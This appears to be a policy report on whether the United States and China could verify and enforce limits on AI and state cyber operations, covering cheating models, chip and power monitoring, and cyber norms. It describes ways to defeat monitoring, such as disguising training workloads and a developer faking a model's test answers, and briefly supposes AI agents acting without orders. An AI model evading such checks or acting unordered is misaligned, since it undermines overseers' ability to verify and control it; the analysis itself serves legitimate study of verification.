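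China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal and argues that the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, should cut theirs first. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi note that all three governments say they support arms control but disagree profoundly about its purpose and what must come before it.

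The Cold War treaties suggest that rivals with opposed aims can still agree to limits, because the Soviet Union signed them while wanting to change the world order. This counts against the broad claim in Trachtenberg (2025), *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the order the United States wants to preserve. A treaty's supporters also do not need to agree on its purpose. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage.

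### Whether nuclear weapons make restraint easier

An agreement needs better detection when cheating is more tempting. If successful cheating yields T points instead of 5, the probability of detection must be at least (T − 3) ÷ (T − 1), which is one third when T is 4 and 90 per cent when T is 21. In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that has a hundred of its own.

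In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons keep the gains from winning an AI race fairly small. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An AI lead might make the United States or China richer and better armed, but neither could safely conquer a rival that could still destroy its cities.

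AI would change that only if it made possible either a surprise attack that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A disarming attack would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop someone from smuggling in a bomb.

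However, Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, warns that a government could attack a rival's AI programme because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that it would fall permanently behind. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate how much AI will help its armed forces. Fearon also accepts that smaller improvements in the ability to strike first could set off a new arms race, as each side tried to make its retaliation certain again. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

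Nuclear weapons therefore make restraint easier as long as both governments are confident they could retaliate, but harder if AI weakens that confidence. They help most with agreements about conquest or national survival, but do little to limit spying, because no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over stolen email. So AI that helps steal secrets is as tempting as it would be between states without nuclear weapons.

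### Compete, negotiate or police outsiders

The case for competing begins with the difficulty of catching cheats. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that AI is not a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein on the same day, with no visible change to inspect. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them and with their editing.)

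They add that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and that any slowdown would help China because it is behind. In the game, a state that keeps its promise while its rival cheats undetected gets nothing. If detection is that poor, refusing to sign is the sensible choice. Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chip-making tools and other inputs, which the United States and its allies can do without Chinese consent. They cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to ten years.

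Sarah Kreps offers a different argument for speed in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the danger is greatest while governments are unsure how far their rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, developers cut more corners when they can see clearly that a rival is close. Kreps is worried about governments misjudging each other, while Armstrong and colleagues are worried about careless developers.

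Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count what a model might do, but their argument is weaker for hardware. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, it can probably track some of them well enough to enforce a limit. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, points out that a chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second and that few suppliers make the most advanced ones. A lead in chips also does little to stop criminals.

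Brundage favors negotiation, arguing that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as models improve. He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for safety and security, with independent audits and penalties that could include losing access to advanced chips. These standards would let both countries keep improving their models, so the side that is behind should find them easier to accept than a freeze. He also notes that verifying past treaties took years of research and negotiation, which is a reason to start before anyone is ready to sign.

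Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might give it distinctive hardware or a digital watermark, and withhold military AI from countries that refused to do the same. They think this could work only if any lead gained in secret would be brief and of little value, and if the rules did not expose company secrets. The cartel would suit drones and missiles better than cyber operations, because a spy agency could use an unmarked civilian model and a watermark on the military version would not reveal that.

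The most modest option is to cooperate only against criminals and terrorists. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping AI-designed chemical and biological weapons from these groups, much as Washington and Moscow had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither country would have to give up its own weapons. Neither would gain much by secretly helping a terrorist make a virus, so the temptation to cheat is small and even mediocre detection might be enough.

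The two governments' interests are less closely aligned on cybercrime. Western governments have long accused Russia of sheltering ransomware gangs, and North Korea's own hackers steal money for the state. Cooperation might also require China to stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, which is how many of them compete with American firms. The United States might have to share warnings about software flaws that its spies would rather keep secret. Fearon himself expects prohibited biological work to be very hard to monitor.

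## Could a limit on AI be verified?

A deal between rivals works only if inspectors can catch a violation in time without learning too much about anything else. For AI, that depends on what the deal limits. A large data centre is easy to see, but inspectors would have no visible sign that a spy agency was storing a few lines of attack code. The table sorts possible limits by what an inspector would have to see.

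| What the inspector must see | Proposed checks | What they would miss | Secrets at risk | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip registers, site visits, satellite images | Small or disguised sites | Locations and total computing power | Researchers have mapped some large sites |
| Training runs | Power meters, recorders on chips or cables, rerunning declared work | Small runs and undeclared sites | Code, data, the model itself | In simulations and small experiments |
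| A model's behaviour | Shared tests | Altered copies and private models | The model's weaknesses, the test answers | Yes, with the developer's consent |
| A model's users | Identity checks, account records | Stolen accounts, downloaded models | Customers' and governments' private work | Companies check their own customers |
| A weapon's software | Reading the code, or limiting visible features | Updates after the visit | How the weapon fights | Older treaties limited visible features |
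| Cyber operations | Spying, whistleblowers, investigating attacks | Unused exploits | Exploits and intelligence sources | Only spying and investigation |

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Nuclear arms control provides the longest record of checking on a suspicious rival. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how often inspectors and sensors detected violations. Detection worked well for violations that produced seismic waves, and an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It also worked at sites the inspectors knew about. The review found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under inspection.

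But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that nuclear inspectors missed. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to ones they were visiting. Governments then created stronger inspection powers, including access to many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure in countries that have accepted these powers, but only Iran has seriously tested them, and he would not know about a well-hidden programme. Ruling out secret activity also takes time. In 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still working out whether 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the stronger powers were hiding anything.

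This record gives Baker qualified hope for AI. Governments accepted intrusive checks gradually, starting with research reactors, so he recommends a limited system that can grow quickly after a scare, as the nuclear one did after Iraq. Governments also found ways to let inspectors near secret equipment. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. AI has no proven equivalent of that cover, and Baker's hope depends on somebody developing one. His hope also applies only to training runs that need thousands of specialised chips.

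### Finding the chips

Chip accounting would resemble nuclear material accounting. Every advanced AI chip would be registered at the factory, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners said. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this could work for new chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three firms make the special memory they need. China's own chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

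Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments with spies and legal powers should do better. They would still have many chips to find, since hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

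Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size holds about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, these chips would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier models take far more operations, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed for one image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a model that needs a 160-megawatt site today would need only a 10-megawatt one in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of an agreement.

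States might respond by also restricting research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, from looking for secret projects to monitoring organisations that declare high-risk work. But a more efficient training method can fit on a page of mathematics, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

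### Watching a training run

An inspector can know where the chips are without knowing what they are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again, about once a second. The site's electricity use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to recognise this rhythm, even when it drifts, using a modest meter outside the operator's control.

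In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of five-minute stretches of training when the operator did not try to hide it. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of stretches in which the site was mainly running finished models. Such a site would therefore set off about three false alarms a day, so a real inspector would need a stricter test over a longer period.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute stretches. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small-scale training, an operator hiding the work also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power to get an equally good model.

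These power readings came from a mathematical model, not a working data centre, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. Measurements on the chips have also proved easier to fool than they first seemed. One such method identified training 98.2 per cent of the time, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest workloads when someone disguised them.

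A power meter exposes few secrets because it records only electricity use, but for the same reason it can't distinguish training a medical model from training one that writes exploits. The method also classifies running a finished model as harmless, so it would not flag someone using one to attack a bank.

Inspectors who want to know what a site is training need records of the work. Chips could keep a secure log, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the security features in current chips suit jobs on a single chip, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The recorder would calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from the traffic and store it with a time stamp. The operator would later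 have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprint. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trust.

Baker later led a team that combined such tools with whistleblowers, interviews and spying, so that a cheat would have to defeat several checks at once. The team's RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), warns that operators will probably be able to get round the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress. Much of the difficulty is trusting the equipment. A Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a log from a chip designed in California, and an American company has little reason to let a Chinese recorder near its model.

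If neither side trusts the monitoring, each could, as a last resort, switch off its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out how expensive this would be, since a country would lose the economic benefits of running its existing models as well as the ability to train new ones.

### Testing a model and checking its users

Verifying a limit on what models can do would require shared tests. Britain's AISI already tests American models with the developers' help, so testing is practical between allies. A rival would also want proof that the tested model was the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of test results as a separate verification problem.

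Inspectors could not verify a limit just by questioning the public version of a model. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors and fake the model's answers, and that the test would miss a private copy used for cyberattacks.

Nuclear inspectors could often check compliance by measurement. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they used a neutron detector to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Shared tests can also leak dangerous knowledge. An examiner needs the correct answers to grade a model on nerve agents, for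 example, and neither government would want to give those to the other.

Checking who uses a model would require account records, which contain companies' trade secrets and sometimes governments' own work. Even with those records, inspectors would miss people using stolen accounts or downloaded models. Few treaty proposals cover such checks. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two require providers of computing power to check who their customers are.

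Employees can reveal violations that no instrument would detect. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start them soon, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They are more likely to expose a secret training project, which needs many engineers, than a cyber operation, which a few carefully vetted officers can run. Anyone who reported a violation to a rival government would also risk prison for espionage. A defector did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

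### Drone software, stored exploits and finished models

A drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that picks its own targets, so inspectors would have to read its code. Lamberth and Scharre discuss two remedies for software changes made after an inspection: a device that alerts inspectors to every change, and hardware that holds the approved code permanently. The alerts could cause a crisis, because a routine update just before a conflict might look like a violation.

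States could instead limit something visible, for example by banning all small armed drones, not only the autonomous ones. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile without distinguishing those that carried nuclear warheads. But armed forces would also have to give up weapons that nobody objected to.

A stored exploit is a file with no visible feature to limit, and a state can keep copies anywhere. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but a rival that sees an exploit can patch the flaw or use the exploit itself. A digital fingerprint could prove that a state had a particular file on a particular day, but not that it had no others.

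Misuse of a finished model is almost as hard to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it excludes smaller uses. A cyberattack can require far less computing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest practice network had a median cost of $168, roughly the price of 15 minutes of electricity for a 10-megawatt data centre.

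A cheat could hide work of that size inside a closely inspected site. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work done by 100,000 chips, the remaining 1 per cent would equal the output of 1,000 chips. That is more than the roughly 750 chips that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without an American licence.

Baker and colleagues think that on-chip records and network recorders might eventually cover small uses too, if a model's parameters stay encrypted and run only on monitored chips. This might work for a future model that never leaves its developer's servers, but would come too late for one that people have already downloaded. Verification is therefore most promising for the training of new models and weakest for the misuse of existing ones, which criminals and spies are using now.

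### How long a verified pause could last

Even a training limit that inspectors can check may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by one economist, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop improving their best AI for 36 months.

The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. If it cheated from the first day while the leader made no progress, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and respond.

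This response window shrinks even if both countries comply with the pause, because they stop research on stronger models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and it has the same gap to close. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

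Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late. If the other side finds out in time, both go back to racing. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that the monitoring would produce, and w the response window in months. The chance of escaping discovery is then e^(−m × w), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Cheating does not pay if

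2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1 × (1 − e^(−m × w))

which works out as m × w ≥ 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m points, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 points more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Points left after paying for it | Better than racing (1 point)? |
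|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

In the model, cooperation fails after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could continue through month 31.8. The model stops there because a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a catch-up time of 13.79 months, which is longer than they have even on the first day, so they would never sign.

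The countries could also gain time if the follower matched the leader's safety research, which would make the pause worth more to both and could extend it through month 25.5. A limit on new chips would also help by directly slowing the growth in computing power, the only thing that shortens the window in the model. New chips are also the part of AI that inspectors could track most easily.

The dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could never start at the original monitoring cost. The length of the real window is hard to estimate. The best American and Chinese models are close in capability, which suggests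 a short window, but the United States has far more computing power, which suggests a longer one.

The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. The amount of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average would still let it succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared permanent defeat would probably want a much higher chance of stopping it.

Gan's monitoring cost includes money and effort but not the secrets that inspections expose. Coe and Vaynman consider this exposure central to why arms control is rare. Adding a loss of 0.3 points per country for exposed secrets would reduce the gain from the agreement from 1.5 points to 1.2, and cooperation would end at about month 12. If the loss exceeded 0.64 points, neither country would sign.

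### Narrower limits on cyber and weapons uses

The link between response time and monitoring also applies to narrower agreements. It favours limits on things that take a long time to build, such as a uranium enrichment plant, over limits on stored exploits, which can do their damage within hours. With Gan's payoffs and a window of one day, monitoring would have to produce more than 11 discoveries a month and would cost about 200 times what either country would accept.

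However, those payoffs are for a contest over leadership in AI. A state gains much less from most cyber operations, so limits on them would need less monitoring, and a shared promise not to help terrorists would need even less. A promise to stop reading a rival's email would still be hard to enforce, because the rival may not notice the theft for years.

A narrower agreement could also use the checks that work best. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test frontier models for the help they give with weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing them widely. The United States and China could declare their largest training runs and let inspectors confirm that the tests took place, and neither would have to stop training. Each would then have some warning before the other had a model with dangerous abilities, but would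 not learn how the other's intelligence services used it.

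## What has restrained states' own cyber operations?

Inspectors could not check how an intelligence service uses an AI model, so any limit on that use has to work without verification. Governments have tried to restrain state cyber operations with law, voluntary promises and threats, mostly before AI models could hack. How well those methods worked is the best guide to how well they would restrain operations that use AI.

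### Law that governments read differently

The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states and allows self-defence against an armed attack. Governments broadly accept that the Charter covers cyber operations, so using malware to burst a dam would be as illegal as bombing it. Very few cyber operations do nearly that much damage. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, and governments disagree about the legality of many operations that go beyond spying but do less damage than bursting a dam.

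France holds that breaking into computers on its territory may violate its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that sovereignty alone creates a specific rule against such intrusions. If Chinese hackers quietly entered a ministry's network in each capital, France might therefore consider the Paris intrusion a breach of international law, while Britain might not consider the London one a breach. Both views apply whether a person or an AI agent carried out the intrusion. The laws of war protect civilians more fully, but they apply only during armed conflict.

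### Eleven voluntary norms

Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for states in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). One is that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or stop that infrastructure from serving the public. Others are that states should not attack each other's cyber emergency teams, should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, and should encourage people to report software flaws. The UN General Assembly then called on all members to be guided by the report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* credits the United States with getting the infrastructure norms it wanted.

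The infrastructure norm covers only activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the United Nations experts added that norms do not prohibit anything the law allows. The norm therefore barely restricts a government that reads the law narrowly. It also concerns damage and disruption, so it does not clearly apply to a hacker who gets into a power company's network and waits.

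The norm faced a serious test within six months. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The United States later blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. A Russian expert had helped write the norm, but it carried no penalty. Almost five years later, American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks, and none has stood trial.

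The CircleID opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* concludes that state behaviour has not meaningfully changed despite decades of agreed documents. That is hard to prove, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. But the Ukrainian case shows that a state could agree to the norm and face almost no consequences for ignoring it.

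### A permanent forum with 193 vetoes

A UN working group open to all members finished its work in July 2025. It was replaced by a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. The new body works in five-year cycles and decides by consensus, which gives every state an effective veto, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Russia and several other countries want legally binding rules, while most Western governments, led by the United States, want the rules to stay voluntary, as Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports. That dispute is older than the new body, and because the body is permanent, delegates no longer face the deadline that used to push them towards a compromise.

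The members also disagree about who else may take part. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and that Russia alone objected to 43. The blocked organisations included security companies and researchers who deal with attacks as they happen. Kommersant adds that European states rejected some Russian applicants.

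States have discussed AI as a threat in these talks but have not agreed on a rule specific to it. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states noted that language models had made malicious cyber activity easier and called for AI systems to be safe and secure. The EU and several developing countries had wanted to give AI threats priority. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel opposed addressing them in depth, arguing that this was outside the group's mandate.

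The subject came up again in July 2026, when France, Japan and Brazil were among the countries that said AI speeds up attacks or helps less skilled attackers. This account comes from UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute made with AI tools and then checked. A smaller group will examine how new technology threatens critical infrastructure, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. The Global Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, so the two discussions could inform each other, though neither body can give orders to states.

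### Rules for criminals and for sellers of hacking tools

States have found it easier to agree on rules for other people than on rules for themselves. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and to help each other gather electronic evidence. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states signed it when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, the EU and Britain were among them, according to Zagaris's *Seventy Countries Sign the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that India and Norway followed in September 2026.

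The United States did not sign the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it was still reviewing the text. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th state ratifies it. It could help Chinese and French police pursue the same ransomware gang, but a government that shelters a gang can be slow to answer requests. North Korea has signed despite its state hackers' thefts, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network. Qatar and Vietnam have opted out of letting the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the convention.

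Export rules apply to the companies that sell hacking tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, including Russia but not China, coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 the members added systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", which gets past a device's protections to take data or change how a program runs. Security researchers objected that the control could force them to get a licence before warning a foreign colleague about a flaw. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American version of the control did not take effect until 2022.

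Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools such as Pegasus, Israeli spyware that governments have used against journalists and dissidents. The following year, more than 20 governments backed a voluntary code of practice. They promised to use such tools lawfully and to supervise the trade, but did not promise to stop buying them. In the United Nations working group, states likewise expressed concern about the growing market but insisted that some uses are legal.

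| Rule | Whom it binds | Legal force | Does it address AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | All states | Binding, with disputed limits | Applies whatever the tool |
| UN norms of 2015 | All UN members, as guidance | Voluntary | No AI norm; states listed AI among the threats in 2025 |
| Global Mechanism | All UN members take part | Cannot impose rules | As a topic for discussion |
| UN cybercrime convention | States that ratify it | Binding once in force | No special AI offence; ordinary computer crimes apply |
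| Wassenaar controls of 2013 | Exporters in member countries | Through each country's own law | Only if someone designs the product for intrusion |
| Pall Mall code of 2025 | Governments that support it | Voluntary | Aimed at hacking products, not general-purpose models |

The 2013 Wassenaar control would not normally cover the AI models that matter most here, general-purpose ones that can write exploits as well as accounting software, because they are not specially designed for intrusion. A company that built an automatic attack system around such a model might need a licence to export that system. None of these agreements limits what a government's own hackers may do with these models, beyond what international law already forbids.

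### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

The best test of a promise between rivals took place in 2015. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing designs and business plans and giving them to Chinese companies. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with such thefts. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreigners who carried out or profited from serious cyberattacks. In late August, a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, American newspapers reported that the government was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. China then sent its top security official to Washington for several days of talks.

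On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for national security. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken personnel records on about 21.5 million people from a federal agency. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

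The promise required little of the United States, which said it already did not steal secrets for its companies. China was agreeing to give up a practice it denied. The two governments could therefore agree to the announcement easily, but they had no shared account of what had to change.

FireEye, an American security company, counted intrusions by 72 groups that it thought were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise, and most of it came too early to be credited to the promise.

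The timing fits several explanations. The criminal charges of May 2014 may have persuaded Chinese leaders that being caught now had worse consequences. Xi was also tightening his control over the armed forces, where some officers had apparently been hacking for private profit. At the end of 2015 he moved military cyber units into a new force. Much of the work then passed to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who tended to be more careful.

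Better concealment could also have lowered FireEye's count of break-ins without reducing the thefts, because the company could count only what its customers and investigators found. The count would also understate the damage from campaigns like that of the hacking group APT10, which broke into companies that manage other firms' computers, so one intrusion could give it access to many clients.

In December 2018 the United States charged two members of APT10, who it said had worked with the Ministry of State Security, and accused China of breaking the 2015 promise. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise, made the same complaint. China denied the accusations. By then President Trump had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports for broader reasons, so a threat of further economic punishment may have carried less weight than in 2015.

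China's promise probably had some effect. Its leaders made a concession they had resisted for years, within weeks of a specific sanctions threat and just before a summit they wanted to go well. But the promise cannot explain the whole fall in intrusions, and whatever restraint it produced lasted three years at most. There is better evidence that a credible threat combined with a narrow demand restrained China than that the promise did so on its own.

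The 2015 wording would also be awkward to apply to AI. The promise would cover Chinese state hackers stealing an American model's parameters for a Chinese company to sell, but not stealing them for the Chinese army. The victim sees only that someone copied the parameters, and may never learn who received them.

### Protected sectors and hidden access

In May 2021 a ransomware gang that American officials said was based in Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days. In Geneva the next month, President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. Biden also reminded Putin that the United States had considerable cyber abilities of its own.

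The gangs kept attacking. In early July the gang REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. In September another gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa and reportedly argued in ransom negotiations that the cooperative did not count as critical infrastructure. The list covered so much of the economy that almost any large victim could claim protection, and the gangs had never agreed to it.

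Russian police arrested 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022, saying they had acted on an American request. The arrests show that Moscow could act against such gangs when it chose to. Almost six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and the cooperation ended, so it is impossible to know whether American pressure would have kept working. The episode does show how easily a larger conflict can end limited cooperation between rival states.

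Volt Typhoon is a harder case because, according to American officials, the hackers worked for a state and were preparing for war. Microsoft disclosed the group, which it linked to the Chinese government, in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies confirmed that the group had entered the networks of several communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The data it could reach there had little value for spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan.

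The group mostly used stolen passwords and tools already installed on the victims' computers, so it left little malicious software for defenders to find. China rejects the accusation, and a Chinese government centre has claimed that American agencies invented the story. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

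Volt Typhoon was not known to have cut off anyone's power or water, so if China ever admitted the operation, it could argue that it had not broken the 2015 norm on infrastructure. The United States would have trouble pressing for a ban on such access, since the *New York Times* reported in 2019 that American military hackers had placed code in Russia's power grid as a warning. Both countries may regard such access as insurance. This is dangerous because a utility engineer who finds the intruder cannot tell whether the access is being held as insurance or an attack is starting.

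AI could make access like Volt Typhoon's easier to keep, though it was not known to be central to the group's methods. The hard part is patient, repetitive work, such as learning how a small water company's network is arranged and getting back in whenever a password changes. A state that once had to choose which utilities to watch could leave an AI agent in each of them. More agents would also make it more likely that one breaks something by accident, as the criminal's tool did at the Australian utility in June 2026.

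### Punishment, denial and the question of who did it

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to happen. With deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, as Obama did with sanctions. With deterrence by denial, the defender makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as a hospital does when it installs patches quickly.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how they interact. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 points to the attacker and punishment costs 20. The attacker's expected gain is:

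10 × (chance the attack works) − 20 × (chance of punishment) − cost of attacking

| Case | Chance it works | Chance of punishment | Cost of attacking | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 20% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Victim identifies more attackers | 60% | 40% | 1 | −3.0 |
| Victim has better defences | 30% | 20% | 1 | −2.0 |
| Better defences, three cheap tries with AI | 66% | 20% | 0.3 | 2.3 |
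| The same, but each try risks punishment | 66% | 49% | 0.3 | −3.5 |

Better defences deter a single attempt but may not deter an attacker who can try again with almost no effort or risk. Repeated attempts stop being worthwhile if each one gives the victim another chance to identify the attacker. AI makes it easier to keep trying, so defences become a less reliable deterrent unless defenders also get better at identifying attackers.

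Efforts to punish cyberattacks most often fail at identifying the attacker. The United Nations experts warned in 2015 that an operation's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government. Attackers also plant false clues. Investigators found that the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces pointing to North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian officers over the attack.

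Governments have become fairly good at identifying attackers, given time. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack. That is soon enough for sanctions but far too late for a leader who must decide within hours whether to retaliate for a blackout. Even correctly tracing an attack to a state may mislead investigators about that state's intent if AI agents acted without orders.

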